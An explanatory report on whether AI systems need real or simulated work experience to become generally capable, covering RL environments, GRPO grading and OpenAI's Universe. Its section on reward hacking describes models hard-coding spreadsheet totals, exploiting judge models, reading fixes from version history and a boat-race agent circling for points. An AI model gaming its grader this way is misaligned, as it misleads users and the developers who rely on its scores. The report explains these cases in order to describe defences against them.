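# Deployment data, on-the-job learning and simulated work as a path to general AI

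## What is claimed, and the terms it needs

Some AI researchers think that AI systems will become able to do most human work only by practising very large amounts of it, in simulated jobs, real ones, or both. The idea starts from the gap between what a language model can describe and what an experienced employee knows. A model can list the steps for closing a firm's monthly accounts, such as reconciling the bank statements, recording costs nobody has billed yet, chasing missing invoices and locking the ledger. An employee who has closed the accounts for three years also knows which supplier always bills late and which branch manager's figures need a phone call. Nobody wrote most of this down, and she learned it by getting the close wrong a few times and correcting it.

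Where an AI system could get this kind of practice matters beyond accounting. If a laboratory can supply it internally, one company might pull far ahead in private. Otherwise, progress depends on firms across the economy letting AI systems into their work and sending back records of how the systems performed.

### The terms

Pre-training, the first stage of building a model, trains it to predict very large amounts of existing text and other data. Most of the model's knowledge of accounting comes from this stage. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

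An RL environment is the software setting in which the model acts during RL. For the monthly close, it might be a working copy of a bookkeeping program, loaded with an invented firm's transactions. A task is a goal inside that environment, such as closing the books for March, together with a way of scoring the result. The grader, which does the scoring, can be a test of whether the closing balance matches the known answer, a written rubric, or a second model acting as judge. AI developers pay startups to copy popular applications such as Salesforce and Excel so that models can learn to use them, as Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*. Fortune (2026) reported in March that one startup, Deeptune, had raised $43 million to simulate the daily work of accountants, customer-support staff and others.

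Deployment data means the records and feedback produced when an AI system does real work for real users, such as the entries a model posted in a firm's ledger and which of them the finance director reversed. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the developer having to train a new version. An employee learns this way, but a model that uses corrections within one conversation and loses them before the next does not.

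### The argument in four premises

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the fullest case that general capability depends on real work. His title plays on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He expects an AI system that improves itself inside a sealed laboratory to get better at the laboratory's tests and at little else. His argument has four numbered premises. The last is strictly a conclusion, but people dispute it separately.

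1. Competence at a job needs practice at that job or at close relatives of it.
2. Existing text does not contain the practice.
3. Simulation inside a laboratory can supply only part of it.
4. So general capability grows with deployment across many firms.

The need for practice is the least controversial of these. Reed points out that models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while remaining nowhere near able to practise law, and he attributes this unevenness to what the models had a chance to practise. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, also describe uneven abilities. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), they wrote that RL tends to produce models that are very good at their narrow training tasks and poor outside them. Tom Davidson rejects Reed's conclusion, but he too judged, in Forethought's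 *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), that generalisation from RL "still seems to be fairly limited".

How much premise 1 matters depends on what counts as a close relative. If practice at a hundred office jobs made a model good at the hundred-and-first, the premise would be true but would matter little, since a laboratory could train on all hundred. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seems to expect something like this. According to Reed, when Amodei was pressed on the point in an interview, he kept comparing RL with early pre-training, where broad data brought broad skill. Reed finds the comparison weak because, after more than a year of heavy investment in RL, he had still seen no compelling evidence for it.

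Reed argues that text about a task is different from a record of somebody doing it. The web has plenty of guides to the monthly accounting close, but the ledgers, emails and corrected mistakes stay inside firms. Programming is the big exception, because the code that people posted online is itself the work. Reed asks how far AI coding would have got, with today's talent and computing power, if the internet had never existed. He guesses that the same progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, though his argument doesn't depend much on the figure. He thinks most kinds of work are now in the position that coding would have been in without the internet.

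The distinction is hard to dispute. Davidson draws the same one in the Forethought essay and calls it data coverage, meaning whether the training data shows a skill at all. For example, an AI company may have many finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one. Laboratories have begun to buy expert trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a skilled person doing a task. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. This is decent evidence for premise 2, since OpenAI would have little reason to pay for demonstrations it could find free on the web. It is also a small problem for premise 4, because OpenAI got the demonstrations without deploying anything.

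Reed gives two reasons for thinking that simulation falls short. First, a laboratory with no access to a job cannot easily check whether its model has got better at that job. Second, some of the information does not exist until real people react. For example, there is nothing to simulate about customers' preferences until they buy or walk away. This second reason draws on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets pull together knowledge that no central planner could collect. Reed admits that it is the more speculative one. It seems right about opening a restaurant but much less so about monthly accounts, where a correct balance exists in advance and software can check it. How much simulation can supply probably varies a great deal between jobs, so a yes or no answer to premise 3 is likely to mislead.

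The three premises together do not quite show that deployment across many firms is necessary. An AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy itself, for instance by building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras. Reed concedes this in a note but expects it to be slow and very expensive. He adds that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift as AI takes over some of them, which would make old recordings outdated. He credits this point to Herbie Bradley, who argued a version of Reed's view before he did.

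The other option is to improve sample efficiency, which means reducing the amount of data a model needs to reach a given level of skill. A model as sample-efficient as a human trainee could learn the monthly close from one colleague instead of from thousands of firms. Reed answers that no gain in efficiency helps where there is no relevant data. That is true, but data on monthly accounts does exist. It is private, so the obstacle is getting access to it and paying for it.

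So a person can accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject 3 or 4. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the first two in some form, including people who expect superhuman AI within a few years.

### Three versions of the claim

Writers often run together three views that share this starting point and disagree about the remedy.

Mechanize thinks simulated work can make models good enough to start learning from real work, if there is vastly more of it. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, all came from Epoch AI, a research group that builds AI benchmarks, according to their profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. Erdil and colleagues wrote that poor generalisation is "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem", and expected richer, more varied environments to fix it much as more text did in pre-training. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett,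 Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that this will require thousands of environments and very roughly 10,000 years of task-time, which is the time a skilled human would need for the training tasks. The founders doubt that their favoured kind of task, copying an existing piece of software, will be the last step to full automation, and they expect models eventually to learn from their own successes and failures in the real world.

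Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that workers are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context and correct their own failures, and that more data will not make up for a model's inability to do the same. Once models can learn this way, he expects the many copies at work across the economy to pool what they learn, which he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In June 2025 he gave a 50% chance that an AI would be able to handle a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and a 50% chance that one would learn on the job as readily as a person by 2032.

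Patel and Mechanize therefore disagree about what on-the-job learning requires. Mechanize expects it to emerge from enough good RL. Patel thinks it is an unsolved problem of method, and that deployment will become explosive only after someone solves it.

Reed argues that only real deployment yields the signal in most fields outside programming. He doubts that a laboratory could invent continual learning by itself, because it would lack varied real problems on which to compare methods. He also sees Mechanize's practice as evidence for his view. The company says that one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. Reed infers that models gain capability one fix at a time, and asks whether anyone expects to go on solving week-long problems all the way to superintelligence. Mechanize would presumably reply that the fixes add up and that general skill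 appears once there are enough of them. Whether that is right depends on transfer, the improvement on tasks that a model did not train on, and only measurements of transfer can settle the question.

### The rival picture

Others expect AI to automate AI research first and become competent at everything else soon after. The best-known version is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online publication Transformer, describes the sequence. In this account, AI becomes good enough at coding and research to improve itself. Within a few months it finds a way to learn as efficiently as a human, and it then picks up new fields mostly from synthetic data, with a little real-world experience as a check. Less than a year after AI automates its own improvement, it can transform the world.

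Deployment data also plays a part in *AI 2027*. In a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, one of the scenario's authors wrote that their only serious disagreement was about continual learning. The author gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, arguing that automated research would compress several years of progress into one. The reply describes the scenario as a gradual move to on-the-job learning, in which developers add a training run each week and later each day, increasingly on data from real work. Patel and the author disagree about whether that data determines how fast AI progresses.

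Among defenders of the rival picture, Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, pays the most attention to data. He grants that today's methods would need an enormous amount of it to automate the economy. But he expects AI researchers working inside a data centre to discover a far more sample-efficient learner, after which a few months of data collection would be enough. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would then learn to do most work within about a year. He thus accepts premises 1 and 2 and treats deployment as a fairly quick last stage. He is less confident about the first stage. He concedes that if RL continues to generalise badly, companies may have to construct data for most parts of AI research before they can automate it, which could cause a significant delay.

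Transformer concludes that the camps disagree mostly about timing. One side expects the world to change within months of research being automated, and the other expects it to take five years, 20 years or longer.

### Who has an interest in the answer

Mechanize sells RL environments to the leading AI laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in its claim that they need many more. Its investors include Patel and Sholto Douglas, who was a researcher at Anthropic when Patel interviewed him. In August 2026 Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion to license the company's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying Business Insider, reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) that by 12 September Google had completed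 a deal, Besiroglu and more than a dozen engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, and Mechanize was continuing under Guive Assadi. The deal suggests that a large laboratory values this expertise, but it does little to decide between Mechanize and Reed, because both reports say Google wanted help with coding, where Reed already makes an exception.

Patel's stake gains value if laboratories keep buying simulated work, but he argues in his essay that more data will not be enough, so on this question he is arguing somewhat against his own financial interest. He also has other commercial ties. His interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, published as Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, carried an advertisement for Scale, a company that supplies training data to AI laboratories.

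Reed is a former researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy. He thinks a slower path, limited by deployment, would be great news, and he tells readers to discount his argument for wishful thinking. Davidson has published forecasts of rapid, software-driven progress that a serious data shortage would undermine. He acknowledges in the Forethought essay that these forecasts will prove too aggressive if improving data quality becomes much harder once AI surpasses its human teachers.

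## How a model is trained on simulated work

Training in the environments that Mechanize and its competitors sell follows much the same steps whether the job is fixing a bug or filing an expense report. A spreadsheet task is a good example because the work is ordinary and software can check the answer.

### One task from start to finish

Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, give an example of a spreadsheet task. The environment is a copy of Excel, the prompt asks for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

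*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process for tasks of this kind. It uses Excel because free alternatives such as LibreOffice lack many of Excel's newer functions. The model receives a written instruction, one or more starting workbooks and a set of tools. One tool finds headers, another reads a range of cells, a third fills a formula down a column, and a code sandbox handles whatever the other tools can't. The prompt tells the model to inspect the workbook, make the smallest edit that completes the task, check the result and save. The model may make up to 20 reads at once but only one change at a time, so that changes don't conflict.

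In a rollout for the revenue table, the model might search for the headers "Region" and "Revenue" and read the first few rows. It might then find one region spelled two ways, correct the spelling, write a formula that totals each region, read the totals back and save the file. After every action, the environment returns a result, which the model reads before writing its next step. In Chi and colleagues' training run, an average rollout took about 20 turns at the start and about 11 by the end. Each rollout has a private folder, so parallel attempts cannot overwrite one another's files.

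The grader then opens the finished workbook in Excel, recalculates it and compares the relevant cells with those in a reference workbook. Text must match exactly, but numbers may differ slightly. The attempt scores 1 if every cell matches and 0 otherwise, so a table with five correct regions and one wrong one scores the same as an empty sheet.

### From scores to weights

The training software has to compare each score with the model's usual score on that task. PPO, an older RL method, trains a second model to estimate the usual score. Chi and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need a second model. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and the software compares each attempt's score with the others. GRPO first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from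 Human Feedback* (2025).

The comparison gives each attempt a number called its advantage. DeepSeek states the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model that it trained to reason with this method:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here n is the number of attempts in the group, rᵢ is the score of attempt i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and std is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how spread out they are.

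Say the model tries the revenue table 8 times and succeeds twice. The mean score is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

The software then changes the weights to make the model more likely to produce what it wrote in the two successful attempts and less likely to produce what it wrote in the six failures. Every piece of text in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a failed attempt contains nineteen good steps and one mistyped cell reference, the update discourages all twenty. This should mostly average out over many attempts, since good steps turn up more often in the successful ones. The update can leave out text the model did not write, such as the values a spreadsheet returned,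 as in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026).

Two further terms keep any single update from changing the model too much. Simplified to one attempt, the quantity that the software tries to maximise is:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

The ratio ρ is the new model's probability of producing the attempt divided by the old model's. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a successful attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

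If all 8 attempts fail, every score is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the top of the fraction 0 for every attempt. (The bottom is also 0, so programmers usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) If all 8 succeed, every score is 1 and so is the mean, and the top is again 0. In both cases, no attempt is favored over another, so the model learns nothing about revenue tables from the eight rollouts the laboratory paid for.

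If only 1 attempt in a group of 64 succeeds, its advantage is about +7.9, while each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. According to the textbook, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all the attempts fail or nearly all succeed. One lucky attempt can therefore have a large effect on the model.

Chi and colleagues ran 60 training steps on 5,928 tasks. Their small model, with about 4 billion weights, went from 12.0% to 23.4% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of 912 spreadsheet tasks. Most of that gain came from better instructions and tools, which brought the model to 19.3% before RL. RL added the last 4.1 points. Microsoft had reported 57.7% for its own Excel agent in 2025, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works on office tasks than of how much it can raise scores. DeepSeek's reasoning run was far longer, at 10,400 steps, and raised a model's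 score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Which tasks are worth training on

A task is useful only if its difficulty suits the model, since a group has to contain both successes and failures. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment startups, leading laboratories and newer AI companies about this and other parts of the business, nine on calls and nine in writing. Most of the quotations are anonymous, and some of the speakers sell environments. Their figures are best read as practitioners' rules of thumb, but there is little other evidence because the market is largely closed to outsiders.

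Several interviewees wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. These thresholds are roughly consistent, since a model that passes a task 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts. The chance falls to about 28% with 16 rollouts, the number DeepSeek used for each question, and to about 15% with 8. The number of rollouts a laboratory can run therefore partly determines how hard a task can be and still be useful for training.

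A task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, for example because the prompt refers to a sheet that doesn't exist. One founder wanted evidence that a person had solved the task without seeing the answer.

The interviewees also cared about the mix of tasks. One wanted some tasks that the model never passes, some that it passes 5% of the time and some at 30%, because training on the easier ones helps the model start passing the hardest. Another wanted tasks to share skills, so that learning to reconcile region names for a revenue table might also help with a sales forecast.

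Barber and Denain add that a laboratory might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The model can still learn from such a task, because at that rate about 94% of groups of 8 attempts contain both a success and a failure, but it would presumably learn more if the same computing power were spent on something harder. A stock of tasks therefore becomes less useful as models improve, and replacing it is expensive, with most tasks costing between $200 and $2,000.

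When a model fails a whole class of tasks, developers often start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate successful examples. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes training a small model this way on 3,000 office tasks before RL on another 1,000. Chi and colleagues used no demonstrations and relied on their specialised tools to give the model enough early successes to learn from.

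### Grading work without a single right answer

The revenue table has a correct answer, but a two-page memo explaining why revenue fell in the northern region can be written well in many ways. Two good memos might have almost no sentences in common, and a bad one might contain only true statements. The grader has to tell good memos from bad ones thousands of times without a person reading each one.

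This problem is easiest in programming. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks the result, so it can grade any number of attempts with almost no effort. But it checks only what its author thought to check. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, though some are much better engineered than others.

Comparing the result with a reference works for tasks with one correct end state. It can be too strict, since a correct revenue table placed one column too far to the right scores zero. It also depends on the reference being correct. Chi and colleagues started from threads on an Excel help forum and had AI coding agents build the finished workbooks without human experts. Their automatic checks removed workbooks that triggered Excel errors and confirmed that formulas could compute the values. A workbook could pass both checks and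 still answer the wrong question, and training would reward the model for making the same mistake.

For the memo, a developer would more likely write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. One criterion might be that the figures agree with the workbook, and another that the memo names the customer whose departure caused most of the fall. A rubric allows partial credit, which also eases the all-or-nothing problem in GRPO. Eight poor memos that score between 0.1 and 0.4 have different advantages, so the model can learn from the least bad of them.

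The wording of the criteria matters a great deal. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* requires each criterion to concern something visible in the record of the attempt, to avoid overlap with the others, and to test whether the work functions rather than how well it reads. Small judging models using such criteria gave stronger and steadier training signals than leading models using generic standards. This suggests that a cheap judging model with good criteria may be enough for much office work, although a person or a model still has to write the criteria.

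There is some direct evidence that rubrics work in training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that GLM 4.6, a large open model, improved after one pass through rubric-graded tasks in a simulated customer-support business. Its success rate on unseen tasks from the same business rose by 11.4 percentage points. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%, but the model was still unreliable.

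Many criteria need a judging model, because no simple program can decide whether an explanation is convincing. In *Agent-R²*, software converts finished documents and slides into images so that the judge can see the layout, and gives the judge both the values and the formulas in spreadsheets. The judge then scores the work against a rubric and reference files. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI's model of the same name evaluates its own outputs against rubrics for open-ended tasks. A model that shares its judge's blind spots may learn to exploit them.

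Developers can also turn much of a rubric into code. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, uses coding agents to do this. Its rubric deducts points for unintended changes to a file because the user would have to repair them. Experts compare the program's scores with their own on each criterion and resolve the differences. This much expert review is practical for a benchmark but would be harder to sustain across thousands of training tasks.

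DeepSeek still used people to evaluate its newest model on this sort of work. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), annotators compared outputs on 30 Chinese professional tasks without knowing which model had produced them. The company explained that automated measures usually miss what makes an open-ended answer good. The same weakness would affect training that relied on those measures.

### When the model games the grader

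In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. With the revenue table, it might enter the totals as fixed numbers instead of the formulas the user wanted. A grader that compares only values would give full marks, but the table would be wrong as soon as next month's sales were added. For some tasks, Chi and colleagues guard against this by comparing formulas as well as values.

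RL reinforces such tricks because the advantage is calculated from scores alone, regardless of how the model earned them. If 1 attempt in 64 finds a loophole and the rest fail, the loophole gets the same advantage of +7.9 as a legitimate success would, and the next version of the model uses it more often. A laboratory cannot easily remove this danger by training on easier tasks, because the model learns most from rare successes on hard ones.

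Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. One researcher gave the example of a task that asks the model to fix an old bug in a code repository whose version history contains the later fix, so the model can look up the answer. The Korean company Upstage deletes the entire history from its coding tasks for this reason, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). It also rejects office tasks that a model could solve from a single obvious file or from memory.

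Closing one loophole often leaves others, and a founder told Barber and Denain that checking a task takes "many many iterations". Judging models are especially easy for a model in training to exploit. DeepSeek chose not to use learned judges for mathematics and coding in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had seen models game them during large-scale training. It had no rule-based alternative for general helpfulness, so it used a learned judge there, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its second stage of RL, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also limits how much the model can learn from that kind of work.

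Scores can also be too low. If the machine running Excel crashes when a model is halfway through a perfect revenue table, scoring the attempt as a failure would teach the model to avoid good work. Upstage logs the cause of each failure and discards attempts that failed because of a crash. If more than half of a group of attempts remains, it duplicates remaining attempts to replace the discarded ones. Otherwise, it discards the whole group.

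### Replication training

In June 2025, Mechanize's founders proposed a way to avoid much of the grading problem. In what Barnett and colleagues call replication training, the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. A grader can then give the original and the model's version the same inputs and compare their outputs.

Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with small command-line tools, such as programs for obscure encryption algorithms, and moving up to websites, professional software and games. Encryption suits the purpose because a program with one wrong step usually produces gibberish. Tasks are plentiful because the internet is full of existing software. They compare this with pre-training, which became possible because nobody had to write text specially for it.

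They also think that the tasks exercise abilities that models lacked at the time. Reproducing a 10,000-line program requires reading long instructions closely, working accurately for a long time, and going back to fix earlier mistakes. A model that stops at something "good enough" fails. This is probably the strongest point, because a model judging the work might well accept something that only looks finished, while an exact comparison would not.

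Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take substantial engineering effort. Nobody can try every input, so a copy of a program may pass all the tests and still behave differently on other inputs. They also concede that the tasks are somewhat artificial. Programmers do sometimes reproduce existing software exactly, such as when they move an old system to a new programming language, but they usually build something new. Finally, they expect that a model that can turn a precise design into a complex program may still be poor at management, or at planning outside software.

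If the model must match a large program perfectly to score at all, every early attempt will fail and GRPO will have no differences in score to learn from. Developers would need to start with small programs or give credit for each test passed. The model may also have seen the original source code in pre-training and be partly reproducing it.

The main obstacle to teaching most jobs through simulation seems to be the lack of a specification. A software product can come with an exact description of what it should do and a working original to run on any input. The monthly accounting close has neither. A finished ledger shows the result for one month, but not what the accountant should have done if a supplier had sent a different invoice.

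### What developers disclosed in 2026

The leading laboratories publish little about how they train models on office work. Chi and colleagues note that the ones building spreadsheet agents rely on internal benchmarks and closed training pipelines. Most of the detail comes from companies and institutes that release their models openly, and their methods may differ from those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

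*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes using RL to train five specialists from one starting model. One specialised in knowledge work, and the others in search, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to decline. The team then merged their weights into a single model, which took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. In testing, the merged model still had trouble with unfamiliar software set-ups, so the team added a round of training on demonstrations. The largest model spent 13.3 days in this part of its training, with 4.7 days on RL and the rest on demonstrations. The institute also released its training code and the pipelines that produce its tasks.

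Long office tasks can also leave most of the hardware idle if every update waits for the slowest attempt, because some attempts take far longer than others. Upstage updates the model's weights while the model keeps working on new attempts, so one long attempt may contain steps from several versions of the model. *GLM-5* (2026), on a Chinese model for software engineering, describes a similar asynchronous method for long interactions.

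Upstage gives the fullest account of office work. It says that real office work is proprietary and that human demonstrations would not scale across hundreds of occupations. In effect, a company with a practical reason to care is endorsing Reed's second premise. Upstage therefore generated the tasks automatically. Its system combines 11 industries with 12 types of task, such as analysis delivered as a spreadsheet or a presentation delivered as slides, and builds each task around real public data.

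In some tasks, the model produces a single document. Others place it in a project folder, which the system fills with varied material about a real company. The prompt does not identify the relevant files, and the answer is spread over several of them, so the model has to learn to search. Each task has a weighted rubric, and the software sends each criterion to either a rule-based check or a judging model. As training advances, the prompts provide less guidance and the rubrics require more expert judgement.

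Upstage reports that the resulting model, Solar Open 2, roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model more than six times its size, on a benchmark of Korean office work. Upstage built both the benchmark and the training tasks, so any misunderstanding it has of what Korean offices need could affect both.

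## OpenAI Universe and other early attempts to train one agent on many computer tasks

The idea of training one agent on a wide range of computer work is about ten years old. On 5 December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a free platform for training and testing AI agents on games, websites and ordinary programs. Because the agents started with almost no prior knowledge, Universe was a fairly direct test of whether a wide range of environments is enough to produce a general agent. The results were poor, and OpenAI replaced the platform after 16 months.

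### What OpenAI built

According to its code repository, OpenAI's *Universe* ran each program inside a container, a sealed software package that behaves the same way on any machine. The agent connected to the container through VNC, a system for controlling one computer from another. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI could therefore turn a program into an environment without its source code, and one agent could in principle operate every program through the same controls.

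The first release had more than 1,000 environments, including Atari games, browser games and small web tasks. OpenAI also intended to include tasks involving forms, email and spreadsheets, according to MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016). The goal was a single agent that could quickly master unfamiliar environments, which OpenAI considered a major step towards general intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI teaches artificial intelligence with Universe software*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* reported that Universe was inspired by ImageNet, the database that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition systems.

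On the day Universe launched, Jack Clark (2016), then at OpenAI, suggested in *Import AI* that strategic competition in AI was moving from static datasets to environments and computation. Mechanize's founders made a similar case nine years later.

The environments were less varied than the headline figure suggests. Most were games, and only a few hundred had a reward signal. In the others, an agent could see the screen and click, but it had no score to learn from. None of the environments involved work similar to preparing a firm's monthly accounts.

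### Why the agents learned so little

RL can only strengthen behaviour that an agent already produces occasionally. An agent with random weights starts by pressing keys and clicking at random. If a web form needs five correct clicks in order, and each random click has a 1 in 100 chance of being correct, the agent has a 1 in 10 billion chance of completing the form. At ten seconds per attempt, it would need about 3,000 years of practice, on average, to get its first reward. Until then it learns nothing, just as a model trained with GRPO learns nothing when all its attempts fail.

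Games that award points continually are much easier to learn. In an early test on Slither, a game in which players steer growing snakes, an agent averaged about 1,000 points after six days of training, according to XinReality's wiki page *OpenAI Universe*. A human averaged about 1,400 after five hours. When points are frequent, an agent can also learn behavior the designers didn't intend. AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* records an OpenAI experiment with Universe in which an agent did not complete a video game as intended. The game was a boat race, and the agent circled to collect points instead of finishing.

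Collecting practice in Universe was also slow. Researchers can usually run a simulated game far faster than a person would play it, but the programs in Universe ran at their normal speed. They also kept running while the agent computed its next move (the repository's documentation says that an agent couldn't take "thinking breaks"), so a slow agent would react to a screen that had already changed. Running more copies in parallel helped, but each copy needed its own computing power.

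Finally, software often had to work out the state of a game from the screen image. If it misread a score, the agent would receive a reward or penalty unrelated to its behaviour.

OpenAI and one of the researchers who worked on Universe have since emphasised different causes of its problems. In *Retro Contest* (2018), OpenAI blamed the engineering, saying that the environments ran out of step with the agent, could run only in real time, and often detected the state of the game unreliably. Andrej Karpathy, who had built web agents for the project, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that the work was "way too early". He said that an agent hitting keys and clicking around found rewards too rarely to learn from them, and that it lacked the representations that pre-training now provides, which a network uses to recognise things such as buttons and text boxes.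 He also said that he had always doubted that games would lead to general AI, and had wanted something more like an accountant.

Both explanations can be true, but they imply different remedies. Better engineering might have fixed Universe if OpenAI's list was complete, but it would not have helped an agent that never reached a reward. Karpathy's recollection deserves some caution, because he was speaking nearly nine years later and it fits what he now believes about pre-training. But *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) described the same problem of rare rewards at the time. It reported that learning stagnates when an agent cannot find a successful sequence of actions, and that this had been a notable problem in web tasks such as booking flights, where one mistake can ruin the whole sequence.

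### World of Bits

Of these early projects, *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) was the closest to office work. The researchers paid crowdworkers to write questions that a person could answer by using a real website, and to demonstrate how to answer them with a keyboard and mouse. A live travel site changes its prices and layout all the time, which would make attempts hard to compare, so the researchers stored the web traffic and had the agents practise on an offline copy.

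They also made MiniWoB, a collection of about 100 tiny web pages. Its tasks ranged from clicking a button to filling in a flight-booking form, and a program scored each one. Universe included some of these tasks.

The agents learned first by imitating the demonstrations and then by RL. They completed a range of the tasks, but the paper concluded that the gap between agents and humans "remains large", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

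The demonstrations did part of what pre-training does now, because an agent that imitates a person is far more likely to reach a first success than one that clicks at random. But someone had to record them, and the agent learned little about anything they didn't cover. Liu and colleagues tried to get more out of each demonstration by turning it into a rough outline, such as "click a text box, then type something", and letting the agent explore only actions that fitted the outline. This made early successes more likely, but a person still had to do the task first.

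### What happened when OpenAI fixed the engineering

OpenAI's replacement for Universe, *Gym Retro*, suggests how much the engineering mattered. It runs old console games in emulators and calculates rewards from values in the game's memory rather than by reading the score from the screen. OpenAI also dropped websites and office programs.

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau et al., 2018) used Gym Retro to test whether practice on some levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games helped with others, with 47 levels for training and 11 for testing. Agents received frequent rewards, earning up to 9,000 points for moving right towards the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for finishing quickly.

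An agent that used PPO averaged 1,489 points when it started from scratch on each test level, and 3,128 when it had first practised on all the training levels together. Four human players averaged 7,438. They had practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for an hour, while the agent got about 18 hours of game time on each.

Practice on many levels therefore helped once rewards were frequent and the software worked. OpenAI took the result as evidence that transfer can have a "large and reliable effect". The effect does seem large for PPO, but calling it reliable is generous, since a second algorithm, Rainbow, improved only from 2,749 to 2,969. The test levels also shared most of their objects and textures with the training levels. After about 50 million steps of joint training, getting better at the training levels no longer improved performance on the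 test levels. Nichol and colleagues noted that transfer might not produce large gains between games as different as the Atari ones.

DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) later tried much broader training in its 2021 XLand project, which generated a vast number of simple games, such as hide and seek, in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agents had no pre-training on text. The software kept choosing games that were neither too easy nor too hard for them, and they became able to play many games they had not trained on. XLand is probably the best evidence that broad training can work without prior knowledge, at least when developers can adjust the difficulty of every task. But all the games used the same physics and the same few kinds of objects, so even years of practice in them would not teach an agent about office tasks such as processing invoices.

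In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used one network for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It avoided the problem of rare rewards by imitating recorded examples instead of learning by trial and error. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. But on an Atari game that DeepMind had left out of its training, training Gato further worked worse than training a network from scratch.

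### What pre-training changed

A model trained on millions of web pages and software manuals has learned that a "Submit" button sends a form and that a return flight comes after the outbound one. Suppose such a model gets each of the five steps in the earlier web form right only half the time. It will complete the form in about 3% of attempts (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), compared with a random agent's 1 in 10 billion. The model could therefore reach the 2–3% pass rate that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted from a new training task, and RL could then raise it.

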